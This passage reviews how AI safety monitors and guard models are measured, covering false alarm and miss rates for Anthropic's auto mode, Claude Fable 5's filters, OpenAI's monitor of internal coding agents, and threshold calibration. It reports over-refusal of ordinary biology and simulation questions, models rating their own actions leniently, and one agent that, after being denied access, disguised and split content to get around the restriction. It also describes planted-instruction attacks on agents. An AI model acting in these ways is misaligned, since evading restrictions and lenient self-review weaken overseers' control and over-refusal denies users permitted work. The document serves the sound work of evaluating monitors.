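*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) varied the model and the rule definitions separately. Beno works at Agent Approve, whose product checks a coding agent's actions against rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Most of the 23 models in his main comparison were decision models, a type released since September 2026 that returns a probability for each question without writing text. Each model judged the same synthetic actions under two versions of the rules, one that defined each rule in a single sentence and one that added examples and counterexamples.

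With definitions alone, the eight leading models caught 85% to 90% of rule violations but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. The models checked each action against 23 rules, so even a false alarm rate of 1% to 3% per rule caused many interruptions. When Beno added the examples, all 23 models caught more violations and 22 interrupted fewer harmless actions. Jev 1.14's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2% of violations, and its interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions.

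He repeated the comparison on scenarios written after the first experiments. These are the results for six models that he had picked beforehand:

| Model | Violations caught: definitions | Violations caught: with examples | Harmless actions interrupted, of 60: definitions | Harmless actions interrupted, of 60: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 85% | 96% | 15 | 4 |
| Perplexity v1.2 | 87% | 97% | 9 | 3 |
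| SubQ Snap | 89% | 96% | 15 | 4 |
| GLiDE | 84% | 97% | 10 | 3 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 88% | 94% | 14 | 4 |
| Clef Flash | 50% | 70% | 3 | 7 |

With a clear definition, five of the six monitors raised fewer false alarms and also missed less, which a change of threshold alone would not achieve. Those five also became more alike, each interrupting three or four harmless actions instead of nine to 15. Clef Flash remained much weaker than the rest, so the clear definition did not make up for its poor ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

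GPT-6 wrote the actions and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again using a written rulebook. The same two models also used the rulebook to write the examples. The examples therefore gave the monitors information about distinctions that were used in labelling but missing from the short definitions. Some of the original "false alarms" were probably reasonable readings of a vague rule. This makes the results weaker evidence of accuracy in real use, but it supports the idea that monitors disagree partly because they have to fill in definitions that their instructions leave incomplete.

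Other studies also find better agreement on concrete criteria. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three language-model judges with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges matched people well on whether an agent had damaged its environment or exhausted its resources, but less well on whether it had followed instructions, which required tracking the agent's actions through long logs. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.97 with clinicians on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. Individual judges' agreement with clinicians ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini.

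Two monitors can also agree closely on a large set of cases. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges read 4.96 million responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.83. Both ranked eight models in the same order of susceptibility to misalignment, whereas Young found reversals. Agreement was again lowest on sycophancy, with a kappa of 0.61.

Changing only the model can have a large effect. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) gave three models the same prompt for a security review, a related task in which the reviewer looks for known problems. On the first dataset, GPT-5.5 found 52% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. On the second, Sonnet found 71%, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus found 37%. Only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus on the first dataset remained significant after a correction for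 multiple comparisons, so the change in order may be due to chance.

Current models also differ in how often they refuse the task. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested whether two models could find messages planted in 2,520 harmful conversations. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 conversations that it answered, but refused the other 741. Its miss rate is therefore zero if refusals are excluded and 29% if they count as misses, while Astra's is 0.2% either way. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its main comparison of monitors for sabotage because the model blocked too many requests. A safety filter that stops a model from reading harmful material can thus be mistaken for poor judgement.

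### Repeated runs

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured run-to-run variation in 17 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose the better of two answers three to five times per question, with the temperature at zero and response caching turned off. The task differs from monitoring, but the repeats show how stable a model's judgement is when the input and settings stay the same.

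On average, a model's verdicts matched its own majority verdict 97% of the time on the easier of two benchmarks and 95% of the time on the harder one. On the harder benchmark, the models ranged from 92% for GLM-5 to 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chance variation of this size could not easily explain Young's results. His pipeline and Sonnet disagreed on 27% of all cases, and random changes in verdicts would not produce a split of 883 to 2. But he ran each classifier only once, so some of the more evenly balanced disagreements, such as those over grader hints, could be noise.

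A model can also give the same wrong verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority in 99% of its verdicts on the harder benchmark, but changed its choice in 37% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. It picked the correct answer only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was just as repeatable, so repeating the same prompt would not have distinguished the two models, but it changed its choice in only 2% of swapped pairs and was correct 96% of the time.

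### Models that judge their own work

Some coding agents review their own changes before submitting them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models rated their own actions more leniently. Each model rated the same action in different settings. In one, the user supplied the action as text in a new conversation. In the others, the model rated the action in the conversation where it had acted, either in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question.

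The models often rated their own actions as safer or more correct in the original conversation than in a new one. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. In a simulation of leaked company documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Shifts that large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

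A stricter threshold could not fully correct this leniency, because GPT-5 had raised its ratings of failing code more than its ratings of working code. Measured against whether the code passed its tests, the area under the ROC curve was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the rating was part of the same response as the code. In a similar test on harmful code, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently help.

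The conversation affected ratings more than any statement about who had written the code. When the researchers told a model in a new conversation that the code was its own, its average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of ten. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found a smaller difference between how models judged their own work and how they judged others'. Measured against human labels, its models scored one to three points lower out of 100 when judging their own responses. However, the two sets of responses contained different texts, so the models' own may have been harder or easier to classify.

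A developer who tests a self-monitor on stored transcripts from another model can miss the problem. In the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved an area of 0.99 on GPT-5's code even when the prompt presented that code as Sonnet's own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work from the original conversation.

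## Records from monitors in everyday use

Companies that run monitors on live work sometimes publish figures about them. Nobody has labelled most of that work as good or bad, so the figures often count something other than false alarms and misses. Three systems from 2026 illustrate the problem: auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent Claude Code; the misuse filters on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5; and OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its own staff use.

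### Auto mode on Anthropic's own traffic

In auto mode, an agent can read and search files without the monitor checking. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because users can review those edits later. The monitor checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. When Anthropic described the system in March 2026, the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

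The check has two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of what the filter flags. Both use the same prompt except for the final instruction. The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on what counts as permission from the user.

Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% means the full check blocked about 40 of the 10,000 tool calls by its staff. The company does not explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it assumed they all were, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, in which case the true rate would be lower. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include the file reads and edits that skip the monitor. If they do, the rate among the actions the monitor checks would be higher.

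The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% reported for the first stage alone would be 3.4 of those 52 actions, which is not a whole number. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not say so. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which could make that stage look better than it would on new cases. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

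In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The monitor classifies this as destructive but treats the request as permission. Making the monitor more sensitive to destructive commands would not help much, because the mistake is about consent. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

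### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where it is hard to tell how much the user has authorised. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and whether they involved a high-risk environment. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something.

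| Actions counted | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 22 of 111 (20%) | 115 of 142 (81%) |
| Only those the monitor checked | 22 of 69 (32%) | 64 of 91 (70%) |
| Cancelling jobs | 6 of 57 (11%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Restarting services | 13 of 40 (33%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Deleting branches | 2 of 10 (20%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Deleting stored files | 1 of 4 (25%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |

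The first two rows differ because 93 of the actions were file edits, which skip the monitor. For instance, when the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs.

The false alarm rate of 19.8% is about fifty times Anthropic's 0.4%. A lower threshold cannot explain the gap, because the monitor blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked and 30% of the unsafe ones, so overall it could not tell them apart. Its d′ is about 3.6 by Anthropic's figures, which is excellent discrimination, but was roughly zero in this test, although the monitor did noticeably better on cancelling jobs.

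One reason is that the safe and unsafe targets looked almost the same. A user might be allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The monitor does not receive the results of an agent's searches, so it often could not determine who owned a job.

The labels also define permission differently from the monitor's instructions. Ji and colleagues counted an action as safe if its target matched the ticket number, owner and environment in the request, even if the request was a vague remark, such as that a stale job "could use attention". Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat a remark like "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. Anthropic's examples of actions to block include an agent cancelling the job whose name best matches a vague request. The monitor may therefore have been following its instructions in some of the 22 false alarms.

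Claude Opus assigned the labels using the full conversation and a list of authorised targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. This is good evidence that Opus applied the researchers' definition correctly. However, the person used the same definition, so the check cannot show whether Anthropic would have labelled the actions the same way.

The difference was larger in high-risk environments, where the monitor blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9% elsewhere. Anthropic's rules call for caution around production systems and shared resources, so the monitor may have blocked some restarts that the user had clearly requested. Restarts account for 13 of the 22 false alarms, but the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time, and each retry could add another false alarm.

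These false alarms did not make the agent less useful overall. With auto mode on, it completed 33% of the tasks safely, compared with 30% without any checks. Tasks that involved restarting services had the most false alarms but also the largest improvement, from 44% to 59%. That is only five more tasks, and the researchers ran each request once, so the improvement could be partly luck.

Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads are so different. In their test, 55% of blocks were correct, because more than half of the attempted actions were unsafe. At Anthropic's error rates, only about one block in six would be correct if one action in a thousand were dangerous.

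### What Anthropic measured next

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans and published new results. Some came from outside testers, including the AI safety company Apollo Research, which attacked the monitor with synthetic examples of bad behaviour.

| Result | What it was measured on |
|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and human testers blocked 13.6% | 1,053 planted commands, one per tester |
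| The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% | Apollo's synthetic attacks |
| 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 6.3% of manually approved sessions | Sessions that a safety system had already flagged |
| No attack succeeded | 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions |

None of these results includes a false alarm rate. A monitor that blocked every action would score perfectly on the planted commands, Apollo's attacks and the hijacking attempts. Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but the company did not compare how often each stopped harmless work.

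The human testers are a useful comparison because they judged the same commands as auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Even if people were much more careful with their own code, auto mode would probably still catch more.

Apollo's result is harder to interpret. After the first round of attacks, Anthropic gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On new attacks, the updated monitor caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. The added context may well have helped it distinguish attacks from harmless actions. But a monitor that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks, and without a new false alarm rate, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more.

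The comparison of flagged sessions is limited because users chose whether to use auto mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. The safety system may also have flagged milder problems in one group than in the other. The hijacking result is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

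Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of session transcripts at one customer, the software company Gusto. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. However, false alarms alone could produce this figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he saw made sense, which is encouraging but is only one person's experience.

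### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Auto mode judges an agent's actions, but the guard models that Anthropic added when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 mainly judge users' requests. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests. Anthropic said at launch that the guard models would catch some harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

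This figure includes correct flags and counts all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with the sensitive subjects, so it is not a false alarm rate. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions involved harmless biology, and the guard models flagged all 40 and five others, they would trigger in only 4.5% of sessions, but their false alarm rate on harmless biology would be 100%.

Outside tests suggest that something like this happened. An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 ordinary exam questions, and *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of medical questions.

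| Questions | Blocked or refused |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| MedQA: medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17%) |
| PubMedQA: questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| RareBench: diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99%) |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 exam questions and refused at most 0.4% of the questions on each of the medical tests in the table. The guard models blocked high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, at a rate too high to be chance. They blocked virology questions less often. The unsigned report emphasizes this difference, but it could be chance, since there were only 15 questions on each subject.

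On MedQA, basic science was the main trigger for refusals, making up 92% of the refused questions but only 45% of the answered ones. On RareBench, rewording the request made little difference, and Fable 5 again refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases.

Okonkwo and colleagues also report that the refusal rate on RareBench ranged from 48.8% to 99.7% depending on where the cases came from, and they attribute this to the original wording. But only seven cases with that wording got past the guard models. The sizes and refusal rates of the four groups of cases exactly match those in the second run, so the variation seems to have appeared only after the rewording.

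The researchers found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered any of the refused questions, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's description. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, but the developer interface returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on switching.

The same article reports how often the guard models interfered with other evaluations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Opus 4.8 step in on about 8% of tasks. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. By contrast, the 15 computer security questions all passed, perhaps because they asked for textbook knowledge and the guard models react mainly to practical hacking. For guard models like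 these, a single average rate is a poor guide to what a particular user will experience.

Most of these flags occurred because Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model so that it could release Fable 5 before it had a more precise filter. A flag on the giraffe question was correct under that policy, but Anthropic counts such cases as false positives because the policy was meant to prevent misuse and the question was harmless.

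### What changed after the launch

Users could not at first see some of the restrictions on Fable 5, which applied to work on developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made them visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the guard models. Visibility matters for measurement as well as trust, because users who don't know that a filter has intervened cannot report a false alarm.

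The larger change came in August, when Anthropic retrained the guard model using rewritten rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, such as understanding symptoms or studying biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained guard reduced biology-related switches to an older model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model, now Claude Opus 5.

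An 85% drop in switches is probably close to an 85% drop in false alarms, because most of the original flags must have been for harmless requests. Anthropic says it raised the threshold by narrowing the safety margin around dangerous subjects, and improved the guard model's discrimination, its ability to tell harmless requests from risky ones. A higher threshold alone would let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic checked that the new guard model still generally reacts to harmful content, but published no miss rate.

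Later versions seem to trigger fewer refusals in other areas too. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can simulate text-based environments, recorded these refusals:

| Model | Items refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |

Nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content, although the benchmark tests simulation, not hacking. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 items about code but only 11 of the 334 about games. Opus 5 refused 73% of items that depended on something more than 40 turns earlier and 41% of the rest, whereas Fable 5.1 refused both groups at the same rate.

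Part of the problem may be how much text the guard models read. They check everything that Fable 5 and 5.1 read, including files, search results and memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's help page for the two models. A user can therefore set off a guard model without typing anything sensitive, and someone reviewing only the user's messages would not see why.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

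OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end, so its false alarms take up reviewers' time but do not stop anyone's work. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's account from March 2026. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought and the results of its actions, neither of which auto mode's monitor receives. It assigns each problem a category and a severity, and people review the suspicious cases.

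Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many because staff had deliberately provoked the agents to test the system. No real session triggered an alert of the highest severity.

These numbers do put an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Even if every moderate alert was wrong and OpenAI monitored only ten million sessions, the rate at that severity would be 0.01% of sessions. This figure is not comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, because it counts sessions rather than actions and excludes any alerts of lower severity.

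Precision can't be calculated, because the article doesn't report how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct. If, for example, 600 came from deliberate tests and were all correct, overall precision would be at least 60%, but precision among the 400 alerts from ordinary work could be anything from zero to 100%. At least some alerts were useful. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and splitting it into small steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them, which made similar incidents less frequent.

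The evidence on misses is even more limited. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI's latest monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company says the test is easier than real use in several ways and acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work.

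Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would put only a loose upper limit on the number of missed cases. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no misbehaviour, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged session in 1,000 contained any. Across ten million sessions, the monitor could still have missed almost 10,000 cases, about ten times the number of moderate alerts.

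## Setting thresholds and correcting measured rates

Calibrating a monitor can mean adjusting its scores or choosing its threshold. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often misbehaviour occurs, so that about 80% of transcripts with a score of 80% contain misbehaviour. A threshold is well calibrated if it holds an error rate at a target, such as false alarms on 1% of benign transcripts. A monitor can have either without the other. For example, if all its scores are much too high, a high enough threshold can still keep false alarms at 1%.

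Researchers can also use labelled transcripts to correct a measured rate of misbehaviour for the monitor's mistakes. The arithmetic is simple, but the corrected rate is often much less certain than it looks.

### Calibrating the scores

To check a monitor's scores, researchers group its verdicts by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right. (A monitor that gives a transcript a 5% chance of misbehaviour is 95% confident that it is benign.) A reliability diagram plots the two figures against each other. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

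ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a monitor gives 800 verdicts with 98% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.4 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on model responses, at 11.4%. Overconfidence was common. On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, but were right less often than that.

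The usual remedy is temperature scaling. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant T (the temperature) and converts the result back to a probability. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases. With T = 2, a score of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 20% becomes 33%.

Every score moves towards 50%, but the transcripts stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. A threshold of 75% on the new scores flags exactly the transcripts that a threshold of 90% flagged on the old ones. Temperature scaling therefore cannot help a monitor that ranks harmless work above misbehaviour. It changes the number of false alarms only if someone keeps the old threshold, and even then a threshold of 50% gives the same verdicts as before.

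The gains in calibration were also small. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a small set of requests that includes many harmless ones with alarming words, to choose each model's temperature, which they then applied to the other datasets. For responses, average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points in eight of the nine models and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% in MD-Judge. For requests, Llama Guard's average fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but that average includes XSTest, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement.

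They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures the probabilities the guard model gives "safe" and "unsafe" for an empty input, treats them as bias, and divides later scores by them. When the input was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, so WildGuard flags any request whose original probability of "unsafe" was above 0.5%.

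This doesn't change the ranking but drastically lowers the threshold. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on two collections of harmful requests. On XSTest, it rose from 5.0% to 25.5%, probably because the model now flagged many of the harmless requests. For the other five models that could judge requests, contextual calibration reduced the average ECE on requests, though mostly by less than three points.

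### Newer guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models, including the team's own LLaDA-Guard. Instead of predicting a label directly, LLaDA-Guard tests whether "safe" or "unsafe" better explains the text. The table shows six of the models. The ranking score is the area under a curve of precision against the share of unsafe cases caught. Log loss measures error and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

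| Guard model | Ranking score (higher is better) | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6 | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best of the six but had the highest ECE, which ranged from 3% on one set of responses to 27% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Part of this may come from differing definitions of "unsafe", because Lek and colleagues ran the model in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. If a dataset labels such text safe, a model that confidently flags it will look overconfident, and changing the temperature will not show which label is correct.

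ECE can also hide important differences. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, which suggests that it made far more extreme mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests detectors of planted instructions, cites earlier work to explain that a low ECE does not limit the harm, since the average hides where in the range of scores the errors fall. For instance, suppose only one verdict in 500 had a confidence above 99%, and half of those verdicts were wrong. They would add just 0.1 points to ECE, even though they might be the only verdicts that block anything.

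A useless monitor can have a perfect ECE. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a monitor that gives every transcript a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the transcripts that contain misbehaviour from those that don't. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary measure partly for this reason and partly because its value depends on how researchers group the scores.

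Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 90% is accurate on a test set in which half the cases are misbehaviour. If only 1% of real traffic is misbehaviour, the prior odds are 99 times lower, and the same score corresponds to a probability of about 8%. A second model's estimate of whether a verdict is right can also be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to make this estimate for a guard's verdicts, and even the best combination had an ECE of about 21% on datasets the models had not seen.

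### Setting a threshold from benign traffic

A team that only wants to limit false alarms doesn't need its scores to be true probabilities. It can set the threshold directly:

1. Collect benign transcripts from the traffic that the monitor will read.
2. Run the monitor on them and record the scores.
3. Set the threshold so that only the target share of scores exceeds it. With 10,000 transcripts and a target of 1%, that means 100 scores.
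4. Count the false alarms on a separate set of benign transcripts.

None of these steps requires examples of misbehaviour, which are much harder to find. Without such examples, though, the team will not know how much misbehaviour the threshold misses.

A few undetected bad cases in the "benign" sample can push the threshold too high. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 transcripts contain unnoticed misbehaviour, and the monitor gives them the highest scores. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate flags 100 transcripts, but only 50 of them are benign, so the actual rate is about half the target and the monitor misses more misbehaviour than it needs to. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold would flag ten transcripts, all containing misbehaviour. For this reason, it helps to have people read the highest-scoring transcripts before setting a threshold.

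Extreme overconfidence in a monitor can make it hard to set a precise threshold. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The scores of one guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, were so close to 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then decided some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of verdicts on the test requests changed between runs, so Karne had to use the majority verdict from three runs.

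The size of the held-out sample limits what the last step can show. A monitor with a real false alarm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of raising no false alarms on 300 benign cases, so finding none in a sample that size shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general formula. To claim with 95% confidence that a false alarm rate is within a target, a team needs at least this many benign cases, even if it sets the threshold at the highest score among them:

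number of cases ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − target)

| Target false alarm rate | Benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases must be independent. Three hundred actions from a single session are closer to one case than to 300. The cases must also match the unit in which the team counts false alarms. If a monitor checks each step but the team cares about interrupted sessions, the team should use the highest score from each benign session.

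Gao applied these rules to activation monitors, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text. One experiment had only 23 independent benign cases for setting thresholds, too few even for a 10% false-alarm target, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao recorded that the monitor had no valid threshold and did not count the zero false alarms as a success.

A valid threshold can still miss every case the monitor is meant to catch. In another of Gao's experiments, a monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 when it judged single attempts at a task. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out a planted instruction.

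### Guarantees from conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns the choice of a threshold into a formal guarantee. In July 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it for monitors that read an answer or a conversation as it unfolds and raise an alarm when any step looks bad enough. The rule is to choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies this condition on a set of benign calibration cases:

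(false alarms + 1) ÷ (benign cases + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 stands for the next benign case the monitor will see. If that case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all the scores. When the threshold produces k false alarms on n calibration cases, the new case can set off an alarm only if it ranks among the top k + 1 of n + 1. With 500 benign cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may produce four false alarms but not five.

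The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for any one set may still exceed the target. With 99 benign cases, the condition for a 1% target allows a threshold at the highest benign score. If many teams each collected 99 benign cases and set their thresholds this way, their real false alarm rates would average 1%, but about 37% of the teams would have a rate above 1%.

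Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. With a 1% target and a 95% share, it needs at least 299 cases, as shown in the table above. It usually gives a higher threshold and so misses more.

Both versions met their guarantees in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. The guarantee already accounts for repeated checks because the researchers counted each whole answer or conversation as one case. Both versions were also competitive with a more complicated approach based on sequential statistical tests, which caught more wrong answers in mathematics but took longer to catch them.

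Weak monitors still missed many bad outputs when their false alarms were controlled. On a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, a monitor based on Llama Guard always caught fewer than 80% of the harmful replies. On another dataset, a model trained specifically for it caught nearly all the harmful responses. On math problems, with about 30% false alarms allowed, a monitor using scores from a separate grading model caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while one using the solving model's own token probabilities caught only about half.

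### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future benign cases resemble the calibration cases. Karne's thresholds, which flagged 1% of the WildChat messages, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations. He had filtered both collections in the same way, so switching from one set of ordinary chats to another was enough to at least double the flag rate. Nobody had checked that every message was harmless, so some of the additional flags may have been correct.

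Bringing the rate back to 1% on LMSYS required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With these stricter thresholds, the monitors missed many more of Karne's 344 harmful requests, which a target model refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

The increase can be much larger when the calibration cases are tidier than real use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, aiming for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on which model it was reading. Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but showed that some detectors missed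 most examples of certain kinds of jailbreak.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports an even clearer failure, in a guardrail based on text similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration cases for either of two models. By the same reasoning as for the 300 cases, the real rate on similar work was probably below about 1.6%. On new kinds of request and source document, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's benign replies and 36% of the other's. The high threshold also left only one of the first model's 11 true alarms.

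Such results are unlikely to be due to chance. Gao used 100 benign cases to set one threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, but it flagged 14 of the 75 benign test cases (19%). If both groups had come from the same source, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%. Adding more calibration cases from the original source would not have fixed the problem.

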